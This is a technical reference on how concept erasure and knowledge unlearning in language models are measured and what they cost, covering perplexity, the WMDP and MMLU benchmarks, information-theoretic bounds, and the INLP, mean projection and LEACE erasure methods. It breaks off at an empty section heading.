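# Measured perplexity and benchmark costs of concept erasure and knowledge unlearning

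## Perplexity, benchmarks and the two kinds of removal

Concept erasure and unlearning are two ways to remove something from a language model after training. Concept erasure edits the model's internal activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a property of the text from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or the gender of the person a biography describes. Unlearning changes the model's weights so that it loses a body of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, but keeps the rest. People erase concepts mostly to make a system fairer or to find out what a model relies on, and they unlearn knowledge mostly to make a model less useful to someone planning an attack. Both can unintentionally damage other abilities. Researchers measure this damage by how well the model still predicts text and how many questions it still answers correctly on standard tests.

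### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the average penalty over a text is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $T_1, \dots, T_N$, *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it in the standard form:

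$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(T_i \mid T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$$

The loss $L$ is in nats if computed with the natural logarithm and in bits if computed with a base-2 logarithm. One bit is 0.693 nats. Perplexity is $e^L$, with $L$ in nats.

Suppose a model reads four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.693, 1.386, 2.303 and 0.223 nats, which average 1.151, so the perplexity is $e^{1.151}$, or 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. Half of the total penalty comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. Unlikely tokens typically account for a large share of the total, so a removal can raise the average by making a few tokens much harder to predict while leaving most of them unchanged.

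Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a given increase in loss multiplies perplexity by the same factor whatever its starting value. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.105, and a rise of 0.01 nats multiplies it by 1.010. For small changes, each hundredth of a nat therefore raises perplexity by about 1%.

An increase in loss of 0.1 nats can be compared with the differences between OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal codebase. The company's recent models are below 0.8. If these figures are in nats, GPT-4's loss is about 0.08 nats lower than GPT-3.5's, which means its perplexity is about 8% lower. Code is more predictable than most prose, so the figures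 do not carry over directly to erasure experiments on other text, but they are a reason not to dismiss an increase of a few hundredths of a nat.

Pachocki also points out that the lowest possible loss is above zero, since nobody could predict real text with certainty, and that its exact value is unknown. Researchers therefore can't say how far a damaged model's loss is from that minimum, but they can report how much it rose from its level before the removal.

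The loss describes a model at the end of pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. The loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but much less useful for describing a finished product.

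### Bits per byte

Per-token figures depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 500 nats on a passage of 1,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 English letters and spaces). If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the model's loss is 2.0 nats per token and its perplexity is 7.4. If the second model's tokenizer cuts it into 200 longer tokens, the model's loss is 2.5 nats per token and its perplexity is 12.2. The second model's perplexity is much higher, even though both models predict the passage equally well.

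The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, whose number belongs to the text and stays the same under every tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Both models in the example score 0.72 bits per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists two related measures, word-level and byte-level perplexity, which replace the token count with a count of words or bytes. All of these measures are reported in the literature simply as "perplexity", so the unit needs checking before two results are compared. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft made the same point about comparisons between companies, in remarks quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a 2026 post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Microsoft could compare its own model's 0.819 with OpenAI's scores because it used OpenAI's tokenizer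 and test text. Without a shared tokenizer, Suleyman expects that labs may need bits per byte.

Even bits per byte is not fully neutral between tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models should all score the same because they have learned nothing, but on English web text the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse with smaller or larger ones. This does not affect most of the comparisons below, because an erasure experiment compares a model with itself, using the same tokenizer. It matters more when comparing how much a removal degrades models from different families.

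The table converts between the units, taking four bytes per token as a round figure for English.

| Rise in loss (nats per token) | Perplexity multiplied by | Rise in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.180 |
| 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.361 |
| 2.77 | 16 | 1.0 |

In the last row, an increase of one bit per byte multiplies per-token perplexity by sixteen.

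### What a removal acts on

A language model passes text through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's representation at that layer. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small models with 16 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, but a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of them can often recover facts about the text, such as a word's part of speech. Such recovery is the usual evidence that the model has inferred those facts.

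Concept erasure changes a model's representations, the vectors passed between its layers, and leaves the weights unchanged. An extra step replaces the representation R with an altered version R' before the next layer receives it. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method of the same name, which aims at linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the representation better than a constant guess could. This kind of erasure needs a concept that someone can label, word by word or text by text, and it lasts only as long as the extra step stays in place.

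Unlearning changes the model's weights and usually targets a subject rather than a label. Developers train an existing model further, using one objective to disrupt it on text about the unwanted subject and another to keep its behavior stable on everything else. A simple version trains the model to increase its loss on the unwanted text while training normally on the rest. Unlearning does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone rather than just harder to reach.

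The remaining option is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. Developers can filter it out of the pretraining data, or they can steer what the model learns from it into a small group of weights that can be deleted afterwards, as in the technique that Wybitul and colleagues adapted for their experiment. Filtering removes nothing from the model, but it belongs in the comparison because a model that was never trained on a subject is the natural standard for one that has supposedly unlearned it. Developers must choose this option before the most expensive stage of training, and a user who can fine-tune the finished model may put the knowledge back.

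### Forget sets, retain sets and the two tests

An unlearning experiment needs a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Unlearning is meant to raise the loss on the forget set, and any rise on the retain set is an unwanted side effect.

The meaning of a cost figure depends on which texts are in the forget and retain sets. Wybitul and colleagues divided English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, by topic. Biology articles, 3.7% of the training tokens, formed the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an "adjacent" set, used only for evaluation, and everything else, including geography and unrelated sciences, went into the retain set. The retain figure alone would not have shown damage to medicine. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took their forget text from biology papers and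 from code and documents on GitHub, and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set for both. They had also collected retain text close to the hazardous subjects, but found that their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common.

The same work supplied the standard test of whether hazardous knowledge has gone, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security (an earlier draft had 4,157). The questions are a proxy because they deliberately avoid the dangerous material itself. Experts wrote them about its precursors, its components and closely related topics, then removed anything they judged too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an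 attacker, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it could.

MMLU, which dates from 2020, tests whether general knowledge survives the removal. It has the same four-option format as WMDP and covers 57 subjects, from law to college biology. After a successful removal, the WMDP score should fall to chance and the MMLU score should stay the same. For both tests, the prompt usually lists the options under the letters A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability.

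Guessing scores about 25% on both, so the baseline is 25% rather than zero. A model that falls from 60% to 30% has lost half of its score but 30 of the 35 points it held above chance. If we assume that it either knows an answer or guesses blindly, it went from knowing 47% of the answers to knowing 7%. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that always choosing the first option scores 22.95% on MMLU, so a score slightly below 25% may only reflect a habit of answering A. Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the practical ceiling on MMLU at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

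### What a removal ought to cost

The word "record" is a verb in "they record", where the next word may well be "the" or "a", and a noun in "the record", where "of" or "was" is more likely. A model that distinguishes the two uses can predict the next word better, so its loss is lower. If someone erases part of speech from the model's representations, must its predictions get worse, and by how much?

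Whether removing information from a model raises its loss depends on what other information the model can use. The neighbouring words are still there and may carry the same hint. Some of what a model infers may also be useless for predicting the next token, so losing it should not raise the loss. Information theory gives an expression for the size of the increase, but a measured increase in loss is not necessarily a measurement of that quantity.

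Suppose an erasure raises the loss by 0.3 nats, which raises perplexity by 35%. Part of the rise may reflect the value of the concept itself. Part may come from losing other useful information in the same directions, and part from giving the later layers vectors unlike those they received in training. *LEACE* notes that almost any interference with a neural network makes it somewhat worse, so its experiments include a control. The control deletes a random subspace with as many dimensions as the concept occupies, at every layer, and averages the resulting loss over many random choices. If random deletion raises the loss by 0.02 nats and deleting the concept raises it by 0.3, the number of dimensions lost cannot explain the difference. However, a random control cannot rule out that the concept shares its directions with something else the model needs.

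Unlearning needs a different comparison, so Wybitul and colleagues also trained a model on data without the biology articles. They stopped each unlearning run once its loss on biology exceeded that model's by a small margin. They treat any further rise in loss as general damage, because they reason that a model cannot know less about biology than one that never read those articles.

A small increase in loss, such as 0.01 nats, might mean that the concept contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions, or that most of it is still there. Linear guardedness only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a concept, and the network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may pick up traces that a linear classifier misses. An unlearned model can also keep knowledge that its answers do not reveal. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the unlearned model's internal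 activations, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, and tested whether it could pick the right answers to the other half. If it had scored well, the low WMDP scores would have shown only that the model had stopped giving the answers, and a small drop on MMLU would have been little evidence of how much removing the knowledge reduces general performance.

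## What information theory predicts about the cost

Information theory can measure how useful it is to know whether "record" is a noun or a verb. The calculation requires entropy and mutual information.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable Y is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach when it has nothing to go on except how often each value of Y occurs:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

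A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is the average log loss of a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.152 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.322 bits when it lands tails. Below, h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so h(0.9) and h(0.1) are both 0.469 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|R), is the lowest average loss for a predictor that also sees R. Mutual information is the difference that seeing R makes:

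$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The mutual information I(Y;R) is zero when Y and R are independent, and R provides as much information about Y as Y does about R. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) prove the link to log loss in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. A predictor that uses probabilities q when the true ones are p has an average log loss of H(p) + D(p‖q). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The lowest achievable average loss is therefore the entropy, and seeing R lowers it by exactly I(Y;R).

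Similarly, if a predictor already has R' as input, adding C lowers its best achievable loss by the conditional mutual information I(Y;C|R').

### Splitting the rise in loss

The derivation from here to the worked examples is original to this reference, though it only rearranges standard identities. Let Y be the next token, R the representation, C the concept, and R' = f(R) the altered representation that the eraser passes on. R must cover everything the later layers read, including the vectors of earlier tokens, because the model can still use information about C that survives at a neighbouring position. Suppose also that R determines C, meaning that C could always be computed from R with unlimited computing power.

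Before the erasure, the best achievable loss is H(Y|R), and afterwards it is H(Y|R'). The eraser works from R alone, so R' holds nothing about Y that R lacks, and H(Y|R) equals H(Y|R,R'). The rise is then a conditional mutual information:

$$H(Y \mid R') - H(Y \mid R) = I(Y;R \mid R')$$

Because R fixes C, seeing R amounts to seeing R and C together. The chain rule for mutual information adds them one at a time, starting with C:

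$$I(Y;R \mid R') = I(Y;C \mid R') + I(Y;R \mid R',C)$$

The first term on the right is the concept cost, which is how much a predictor working from R' would gain if it were given the concept back. The second is the collateral cost, which is what the predictor would still be missing after that. Suppose R consists of two independent fair bits, C and W, and the next token depends only on W. If an eraser deletes C and keeps W, both terms are zero. If it also deletes W, the collateral cost rises to one bit and the concept cost stays at zero.

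R does not always determine C. Part-of-speech labels, for example, usually come from a tagger that reads the whole sentence, including the word the model has to predict. Such a label can contain information about Y that R lacks. The sum of the two terms then exceeds the true rise by I(Y;C|R), the amount of that extra information.

### What a real network adds

So far the predictor has been ideal. A real network's loss is H(Y|R) + g, where g is its distance from the best achievable loss. After the erasure, the later layers receive R' but still have the weights they learned for R. If someone retrained them on R', their loss would be H(Y|R') + g′, where g′ is the distance that remains after retraining. Without retraining they lose a further amount M, the mismatch cost. The measured rise is therefore:

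$$\Delta L = I(Y;C \mid R') + I(Y;R \mid R',C) + M + (g' - g)$$

The last bracket can completely offset the rise in the best achievable loss. If a network ignores the concept and gives two possible next tokens 50% each, its loss is 1 bit both before and after the erasure, even though the concept would have let it predict the right token 90% of the time. The best achievable loss rises by 0.531 bits, but the measured rise is zero because the network was already 0.531 bits from the optimum before the erasure. The information terms include everything a network could have used, so they can differ from the measured rise, which depends on what that particular network did use.

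The bracket can also be negative after retraining, because an eraser might by accident leave the remaining information in a form that the retrained layers can use more easily. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of mutual information for predictors of limited ability. Its example is an encrypted message. In principle the message has the same information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Processing can therefore create usable information, even though it can never create information in the original sense.

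Some evidence on the size of M comes from ablation, in which researchers replace the output of one part of a network and measure how much the loss rises. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of the replacement. Deletion removes information about the input. What they call spoofing makes the network treat the input as a different one, or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. They tested GPT-2-small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Replacing a component's output with zeros, with its average or with its value on a random other sentence deletes all its information about the current sentence, so these methods differ only in spoofing. Li and Janson then searched for the constant that raises the loss least. For the median component, the rise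 in loss with that constant was 11.1% of the rise with zeros, 33.0% of that with the average and 17.7% of that with random values.

Most of the apparent damage from the usual methods was therefore not due to missing information. The percentages do not carry over to concept erasure, because they come from one narrow task, with loss measured against the intact model's own predictions. Ablation also removes a whole component, whereas an eraser such as LEACE changes each vector as little as possible. Still, the percentages are a good reason not to attribute all of a measured rise in loss to missing information.

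### A floor under the cost

How low can the concept cost be? Let e be the number of bits about the concept that remain in the altered representation, so e = I(R';C). The total information that Y and R' together hold about C is the same whichever of them comes first:

$$I(C;R') + I(C;Y \mid R') = I(C;Y) + I(C;R' \mid Y)$$

Rearranging gives the concept cost:

$$I(Y;C \mid R') = I(Y;C) - e + I(C;R' \mid Y)$$

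Neither the last term nor the collateral cost can be negative, so the best achievable loss must rise by at least I(Y;C) − e. With perfect erasure, e = 0 and the minimum increase is I(Y;C), all the information that the concept alone provides about the next token.

The floor holds for any eraser and any architecture. It depends only on the joint distribution of the concept and the next token in text, which researchers can estimate by counting. Neighbouring words may carry the same information about the concept as the erased vector. If that information survives in them, e is above zero and the floor is lower. The floor applies in full when the eraser removes the information everywhere, including from those words.

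**Example 1 (perfect erasure).** Suppose "record" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, and the next word is always "of" or "the". After the noun it is "of" 90% of the time, and after the verb it is "the" 90% of the time. R contains only the part of speech. With that information, the lowest achievable loss is h(0.1), or 0.469 bits. Without it, the two words are equally likely and the loss is 1 bit. Erasure therefore raises the loss by 0.531 bits, which is exactly I(Y;C), and multiplies perplexity by 1.44.

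**Example 2: partial erasure.** The eraser now flips the part of speech a quarter of the time and passes on the result. R' still has 1 − h(0.25) = 0.189 bits about the concept, so the floor on the rise in loss is 0.531 − 0.189 = 0.342 bits. Predicting the next word from R' gives the right answer with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the loss is h(0.3) = 0.881 bits, an actual rise of 0.412. The floor is 0.070 bits too low because it is calculated as if all 0.189 bits about the part of speech helped predict Y, but R' has only 0.119 bits about the next word. A classifier could still read the part of speech from R' with 75% accuracy, even though erasure has removed 78% of the information about the next word.

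**Example 3: a concept that matters only in combination.** Let C and W be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (Y = C xor W). C alone provides no information about Y, so I(Y;C) = 0 and the floor is zero. A predictor with both bits is always right. If an eraser deletes C and keeps W, the predictor can only guess, and its loss rises by one bit, all of it concept cost. In text, this would be a next word that depends only on whether two earlier words match.

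The third example has another perfect eraser, which loses no information about Y. It replaces the two bits with a single bit that records whether they differ. This bit is independent of C and equal to Y. The full-bit loss therefore comes from the choice of eraser, and the lower bound of zero is attainable.

Finding an eraser that doesn't worsen the network's predictions, however, requires knowing what the network will predict. LEACE uses only the representation and the concept labels. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) built an eraser that can also use the labels of a chosen task. It removes the concept in small steps, and the objective at each step favors keeping information about the task. Their experiments measured performance on classification tasks, not next-token loss. Erasure preserved more of that performance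 when the representations came from more capable models, which keep different properties better separated.

### A sharper result for yes-or-no variables

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact minimum increase in loss from perfect erasure in a special case. Y and C are both binary, and R determines both, so the loss before erasure is zero. Let Δ be the difference in the probability that Y = 1 between the two values of C. Perfect erasure then raises the loss by at least Δ · H(C), and some eraser achieves this minimum.

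With the probabilities from the "record" example, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and H(C) is 1 bit, so the cost of erasure is 0.8 bits instead of 0.531. The cost is higher because this R also contains whatever decides the remaining 10% of cases, and an eraser cannot keep all of that without revealing C. The cost also depends on how common the concept is. If C holds in one text out of ten and Δ stays the same, H(C) falls to 0.469 bits and the cost falls to 0.375 bits.

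Next tokens are rarely certain, which limits how far this applies to language models. Zhao and colleagues add in a footnote that Δ · H(C) is still an additional cost when R does not fix Y. If "additional" means on top of the original loss, the first example is a counterexample, since the formula gives 0.8 bits but the loss rises by only 0.531 bits. The loss after erasure in that example is 1 bit, so the formula still gives a valid lower bound on it.

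Zhao and colleagues also prove the reverse, that a representation that keeps all the information about Y must keep at least I(Y;C) bits about C. The floor derived above likewise implies that if the best achievable loss has not risen, e must be at least I(Y;C), so a concept that helps prediction cannot have been fully erased.

### When a concept is free to remove

Erasing some concepts should not raise perplexity. For example, whether a token's position in a document is odd or even gives almost no information about the next token, either alone or together with the rest of the text. If an eraser removes only this concept, both information terms are close to zero.

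Erasure loses no information about the next token if the concept adds nothing for a predictor that already sees R' and the eraser removes nothing else useful. Independence between the concept and the next token is not enough, as the third example showed. Even when both conditions hold, the mismatch may keep the measured rise above zero.

### Why linear guardedness gives no floor

The lower bound of I(Y;C) applies only when no information about the concept remains. Linear guardedness is a much weaker condition. *LEACE* proves that it holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept, so the groups can still differ in every other way.

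Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters of points in a plane, one in each quadrant. Suppose the clusters are equally large, and the concept is "yes" in the upper right and lower left and "no" in the other two. The average of each group is then at the centre, and no linear classifier does better than a constant guess. But the quadrant still determines the concept, so all H(C) bits remain and e = H(C). The floor I(Y;C) − e is therefore zero or below, and the best achievable loss need not rise.

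Ravfogel and colleagues show that even a linear output layer can exploit this, contrary to earlier work. The layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum, but the softmax that turns the scores into probabilities is nonlinear. With four classes, and weights that point into the four quadrants, the layer can identify the quadrant with near certainty, which reveals the concept. With only two classes, they prove that the predictions cannot leak the concept, under a simplifying assumption about the classifiers. A language model's output layer is a classifier of this kind with tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. The protection is weaker still at earlier layers, because nonlinear layers follow them.

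Experiments usually estimate e by training a classifier on R', but as *LEACE* points out, the information a limited classifier can extract is only a lower bound on the mutual information. Underestimating e makes the computed floor too high. If a linear classifier performs at chance, the true floor could still be anywhere from zero to I(Y;C), the minimum rise predicted by setting e = 0. Stronger classifiers narrow the range. Akbari and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover concepts that earlier nonlinear erasers were meant to have removed.

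The opposite error is also possible. *LEACE* mentions that a representation could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form. Then e would be at its maximum and the floor would vanish, but no practical network could decrypt the concept, so the network's loss would rise as if the concept had been erased.

### How much of a representation can survive

Related research studies how much of the whole representation an eraser can keep, regardless of what anyone wants to predict from it. This work began in privacy research, where Makhdoumi and colleagues considered a user who wants to release some data but hide a correlated private fact. Their optimisation problem, the privacy funnel, minimises the information leaked about the private fact while keeping at least a given amount of information about the data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) applies the same problem to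 representations, under the name erasure funnel.

Its assumptions are that the eraser sees only R, that R, R' and C each have finitely many possible values, that no value of R occurs with two different values of C, and that R has more possible values than C. Under these assumptions, if erasure is perfect,

$$I(R';R) \le H(R \mid C)$$

The proof starts from another form of the chain rule:

$$I(R';R) = I(R';C) + I(R';R \mid C) - I(R';C \mid R)$$

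The first term on the right is zero because the erasure is perfect. The last is zero because R' comes from R alone. The remaining term, I(R';R|C), cannot exceed H(R|C), and equals it when R' and C together determine R. Since R determines C, H(R|C) equals H(R) − H(C), so perfect erasure must destroy at least H(C) bits of information about the original vector.

For four equally likely vectors, two for each value of a binary concept, H(R) is 2 bits and H(C) is 1 bit, so perfect erasure can preserve at most H(R|C) = 1 bit. An eraser reaches this limit by mapping the first vector of each pair to one output and the second to another. This works because the two pairs have the same probabilities up to relabelling. If one pair had a 90/10 split and the other 50/50, no one-to-one mapping could give both pairs the same output distribution. Perfect erasure would still be possible, but it would preserve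 less than H(R|C). For such cases, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses a randomised mapping designed to preserve as much information as possible.

The erasure funnel describes what happens when some leakage is acceptable. Let ε(u) be the smallest possible leakage about the concept for an eraser that keeps at least u bits about R. Then

$$\max\{0,\; u - H(R \mid C)\} \;\le\; \varepsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\, I(C;R)}{H(R)}$$

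These bounds come from *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017). The upper bound is the leakage of a crude eraser that sometimes outputs R unchanged and otherwise outputs a blank. For the four equally likely vectors, any eraser that keeps 1.5 bits leaks at least 0.5 bits about the concept, and the best one leaks at most 0.75 bits.

None of this bounds the loss on a task. If the four vectors are the four combinations of C and W from the third example, an eraser that outputs W keeps the maximum of 1 bit. With this same eraser, the change in the best achievable loss depends on how the next token relates to C and W. The loss does not change if the token depends only on W, rises by 0.531 bits if the token agrees with C 90% of the time and is independent of W, and rises by 1 bit if the token is C xor W.

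Reaching the bound still limits how much the loss can rise, which is again this reference's own derivation. An eraser that reaches the bound lets someone with R' and C recover R, so its collateral cost is zero for every possible Y. The concept cost never exceeds H(C), because learning C cannot provide more information than C contains. For such an eraser, the best achievable loss rises by between I(Y;C) and H(C). With a fair binary concept, the rise is at most 1 bit per token.

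*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares mutual information with the bounds only on artificial data, using two groups of 10,000 three-dimensional vectors each. Its method reached the bound only when the two groups had matching distributions. LEACE and another linear method kept much of the information but did not fully remove the concept, while two nonlinear methods removed the concept and much of the other information.

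The paper's experiments on "GPT-4 representations" used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. The texts were online comments that mentioned a religion, and the concept to be erased was which religion. Mutual information is too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so the experimenters trained a small neural network to reconstruct the original vector from the erased one and reported its squared error. By that measure, the method preserved about as much information as earlier nonlinear erasers. It also leaked less about religion. Erasure made predictions of a comment's toxicity only slightly less accurate. Neither reconstruction error nor toxicity accuracy is a next-token loss, and no language model continued a text from the erased vectors.

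The assumption that no vector occurs with two values of the concept is also doubtful in practice. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) notes that real concept classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. Its extension to continuous representations therefore first assumes a classifier that never errs, and the paper then works out how misclassified vectors prevent perfect erasure in practice.

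Saillenfest also notes that the theory leaves much freedom. Any one-to-one matching between groups with the same probabilities reaches the bound, including one that gives a comment about gardening and a comment about tax the same output. *MUtE* narrows the choice by favouring matches between vectors that differ by roughly the shift between the two group averages. In information-theoretic terms, an arbitrary matching would be just as good, with perfect erasure and no collateral cost. But a language model's later layers, trained on the original vectors, could process the result poorly, and the mismatch cost could be larger than all the other costs combined.

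## Erasing a concept from one layer of a model

Researchers usually erase a concept by deleting a few directions from the representation and leaving the rest roughly where it was. Most of the experiments below use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, whose representations have 768 numbers each. A direction in this 768-dimensional space is a vector $w$ of length 1. Deleting it from a representation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

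$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

This operation is an orthogonal projection. Iterative nullspace projection, mean projection and LEACE all delete directions, but they differ in how they choose those directions and how they change the rest of the vector.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, finds its directions by training classifiers:

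1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier's weights point along, so that it gives the same answer for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered representations, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each round deletes one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and up to $k$ directions for a concept with $k$ values. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each hold part of the information. In one set of word vectors, a linear classifier initially separated masculine from feminine words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

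The repetition is also INLP's main weakness. The classifiers are usually support vector machines, whose weights depend mostly on the points near the boundary between the classes, so a single round can leave much of the difference between the classes in place. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the classifiers can also rely on the wrong features. Suppose the concept is gender, the task is to predict someone's profession, and the two are correlated. Even if the gender features alone would predict gender perfectly, a classifier trained to maximize the margin between the classes may put some weight on the profession features, because that widens the margin. Deleting its direction then damages the profession features, and task accuracy can fall even if the model never used gender. With enough rounds, INLP can delete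 everything in the representation.

### Mean projection

Mean projection, described in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), needs no classifier. It takes the difference between the average vectors of two classes and deletes that direction, so both classes then have the same average. A concept with $k$ values needs $k-1$ deletions. The method is sensitive to outliers, because a few can pull an average away from most of its class.

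On word vectors, one mean projection erased the concept as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP also raised the vectors' correlation with human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement when they followed the mean projection with random deletions, which suggests that many of INLP's deletions act much like random ones.

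### LEACE

Mean projection works because, as *LEACE* proves, linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. *LEACE* shows that equal means are sufficient by replacing each vector with the mean of its class. For a linear classifier and a convex loss such as cross-entropy, this replacement never raises the average loss. If the class means are equal, every vector becomes the same vector, and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. It therefore cannot beat a constant guess on the original vectors either.

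Conversely, if the class means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's weights is not zero at the best constant guess. A small change in the weights therefore lowers the loss, so some linear classifier does better than any constant guess.

To turn the theorem into an algorithm, we write the concept label $Z$ as a vector with a single one and zeros elsewhere, and call its covariance with the representation $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Each column of this matrix is one class's mean minus the overall mean, multiplied by that class's frequency. An eraser of the form $Px + b$ equalises the class means exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, so $P$ must delete every direction in which the means differ. For $k$ classes, these directions span at most $k-1$ dimensions.

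The condition fixes what an eraser must delete but not where it puts what remains. LEACE uses that freedom to move the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

$W$ is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of $X$. Multiplying by it gives the vectors the same variance in every direction. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ then projects the whitened vector onto the directions where the class means differ. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector to erase the concept.

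A two-dimensional example from *LEACE* shows why whitening helps. Let the first coordinate $X_1$ and the concept $Z$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the second coordinate be their sum, $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. The class means differ only in the second coordinate. Mean projection sets this coordinate to zero, which moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with $X_1$, the best estimate of $X_2$ without the concept, which reduces the average squared distance to 1.

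Both methods leave only the information in $X_1$, so they have the same concept cost and the same collateral cost. But a later layer that reads the second coordinate receives a constant zero after mean projection and a reasonable approximation of its original value after LEACE. If nobody retrains that layer, its mismatch cost will probably be lower with LEACE.

Deleting exactly the right direction can still weaken other features. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that if another feature's direction has cosine $\rho$ with the deleted one, an orthogonal projection shrinks that feature to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. A cosine of 0.6 leaves 80% of the length, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44%. A retrained layer could amplify the weakened signal, so the damage is mostly mismatch. If the two directions coincide, the other feature disappears entirely, and the damage is collateral.

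### Amnesic probing

If a classifier can read part of speech from BERT's representations, the information is there, but BERT may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed to test whether it does by erasing the property and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting words, its usual task. They used INLP to erase properties from BERT's last layer, then passed the result to the output layer, which turns each vector into probabilities for words.

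The test has two controls. The first, later used in *LEACE* too, deletes as many random directions as the eraser did. If this does as much damage as erasure, there is no evidence that the property mattered. The second restores the true labels by attaching a short vector representing the correct label to each erased vector, then retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the damage; otherwise, the eraser has also removed something else.

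Some properties were easy to detect but made no difference to the predictions. A linear classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this property left word accuracy at 94.21%, slightly above the original 94.00%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last.

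### What erasure did to BERT's predictions

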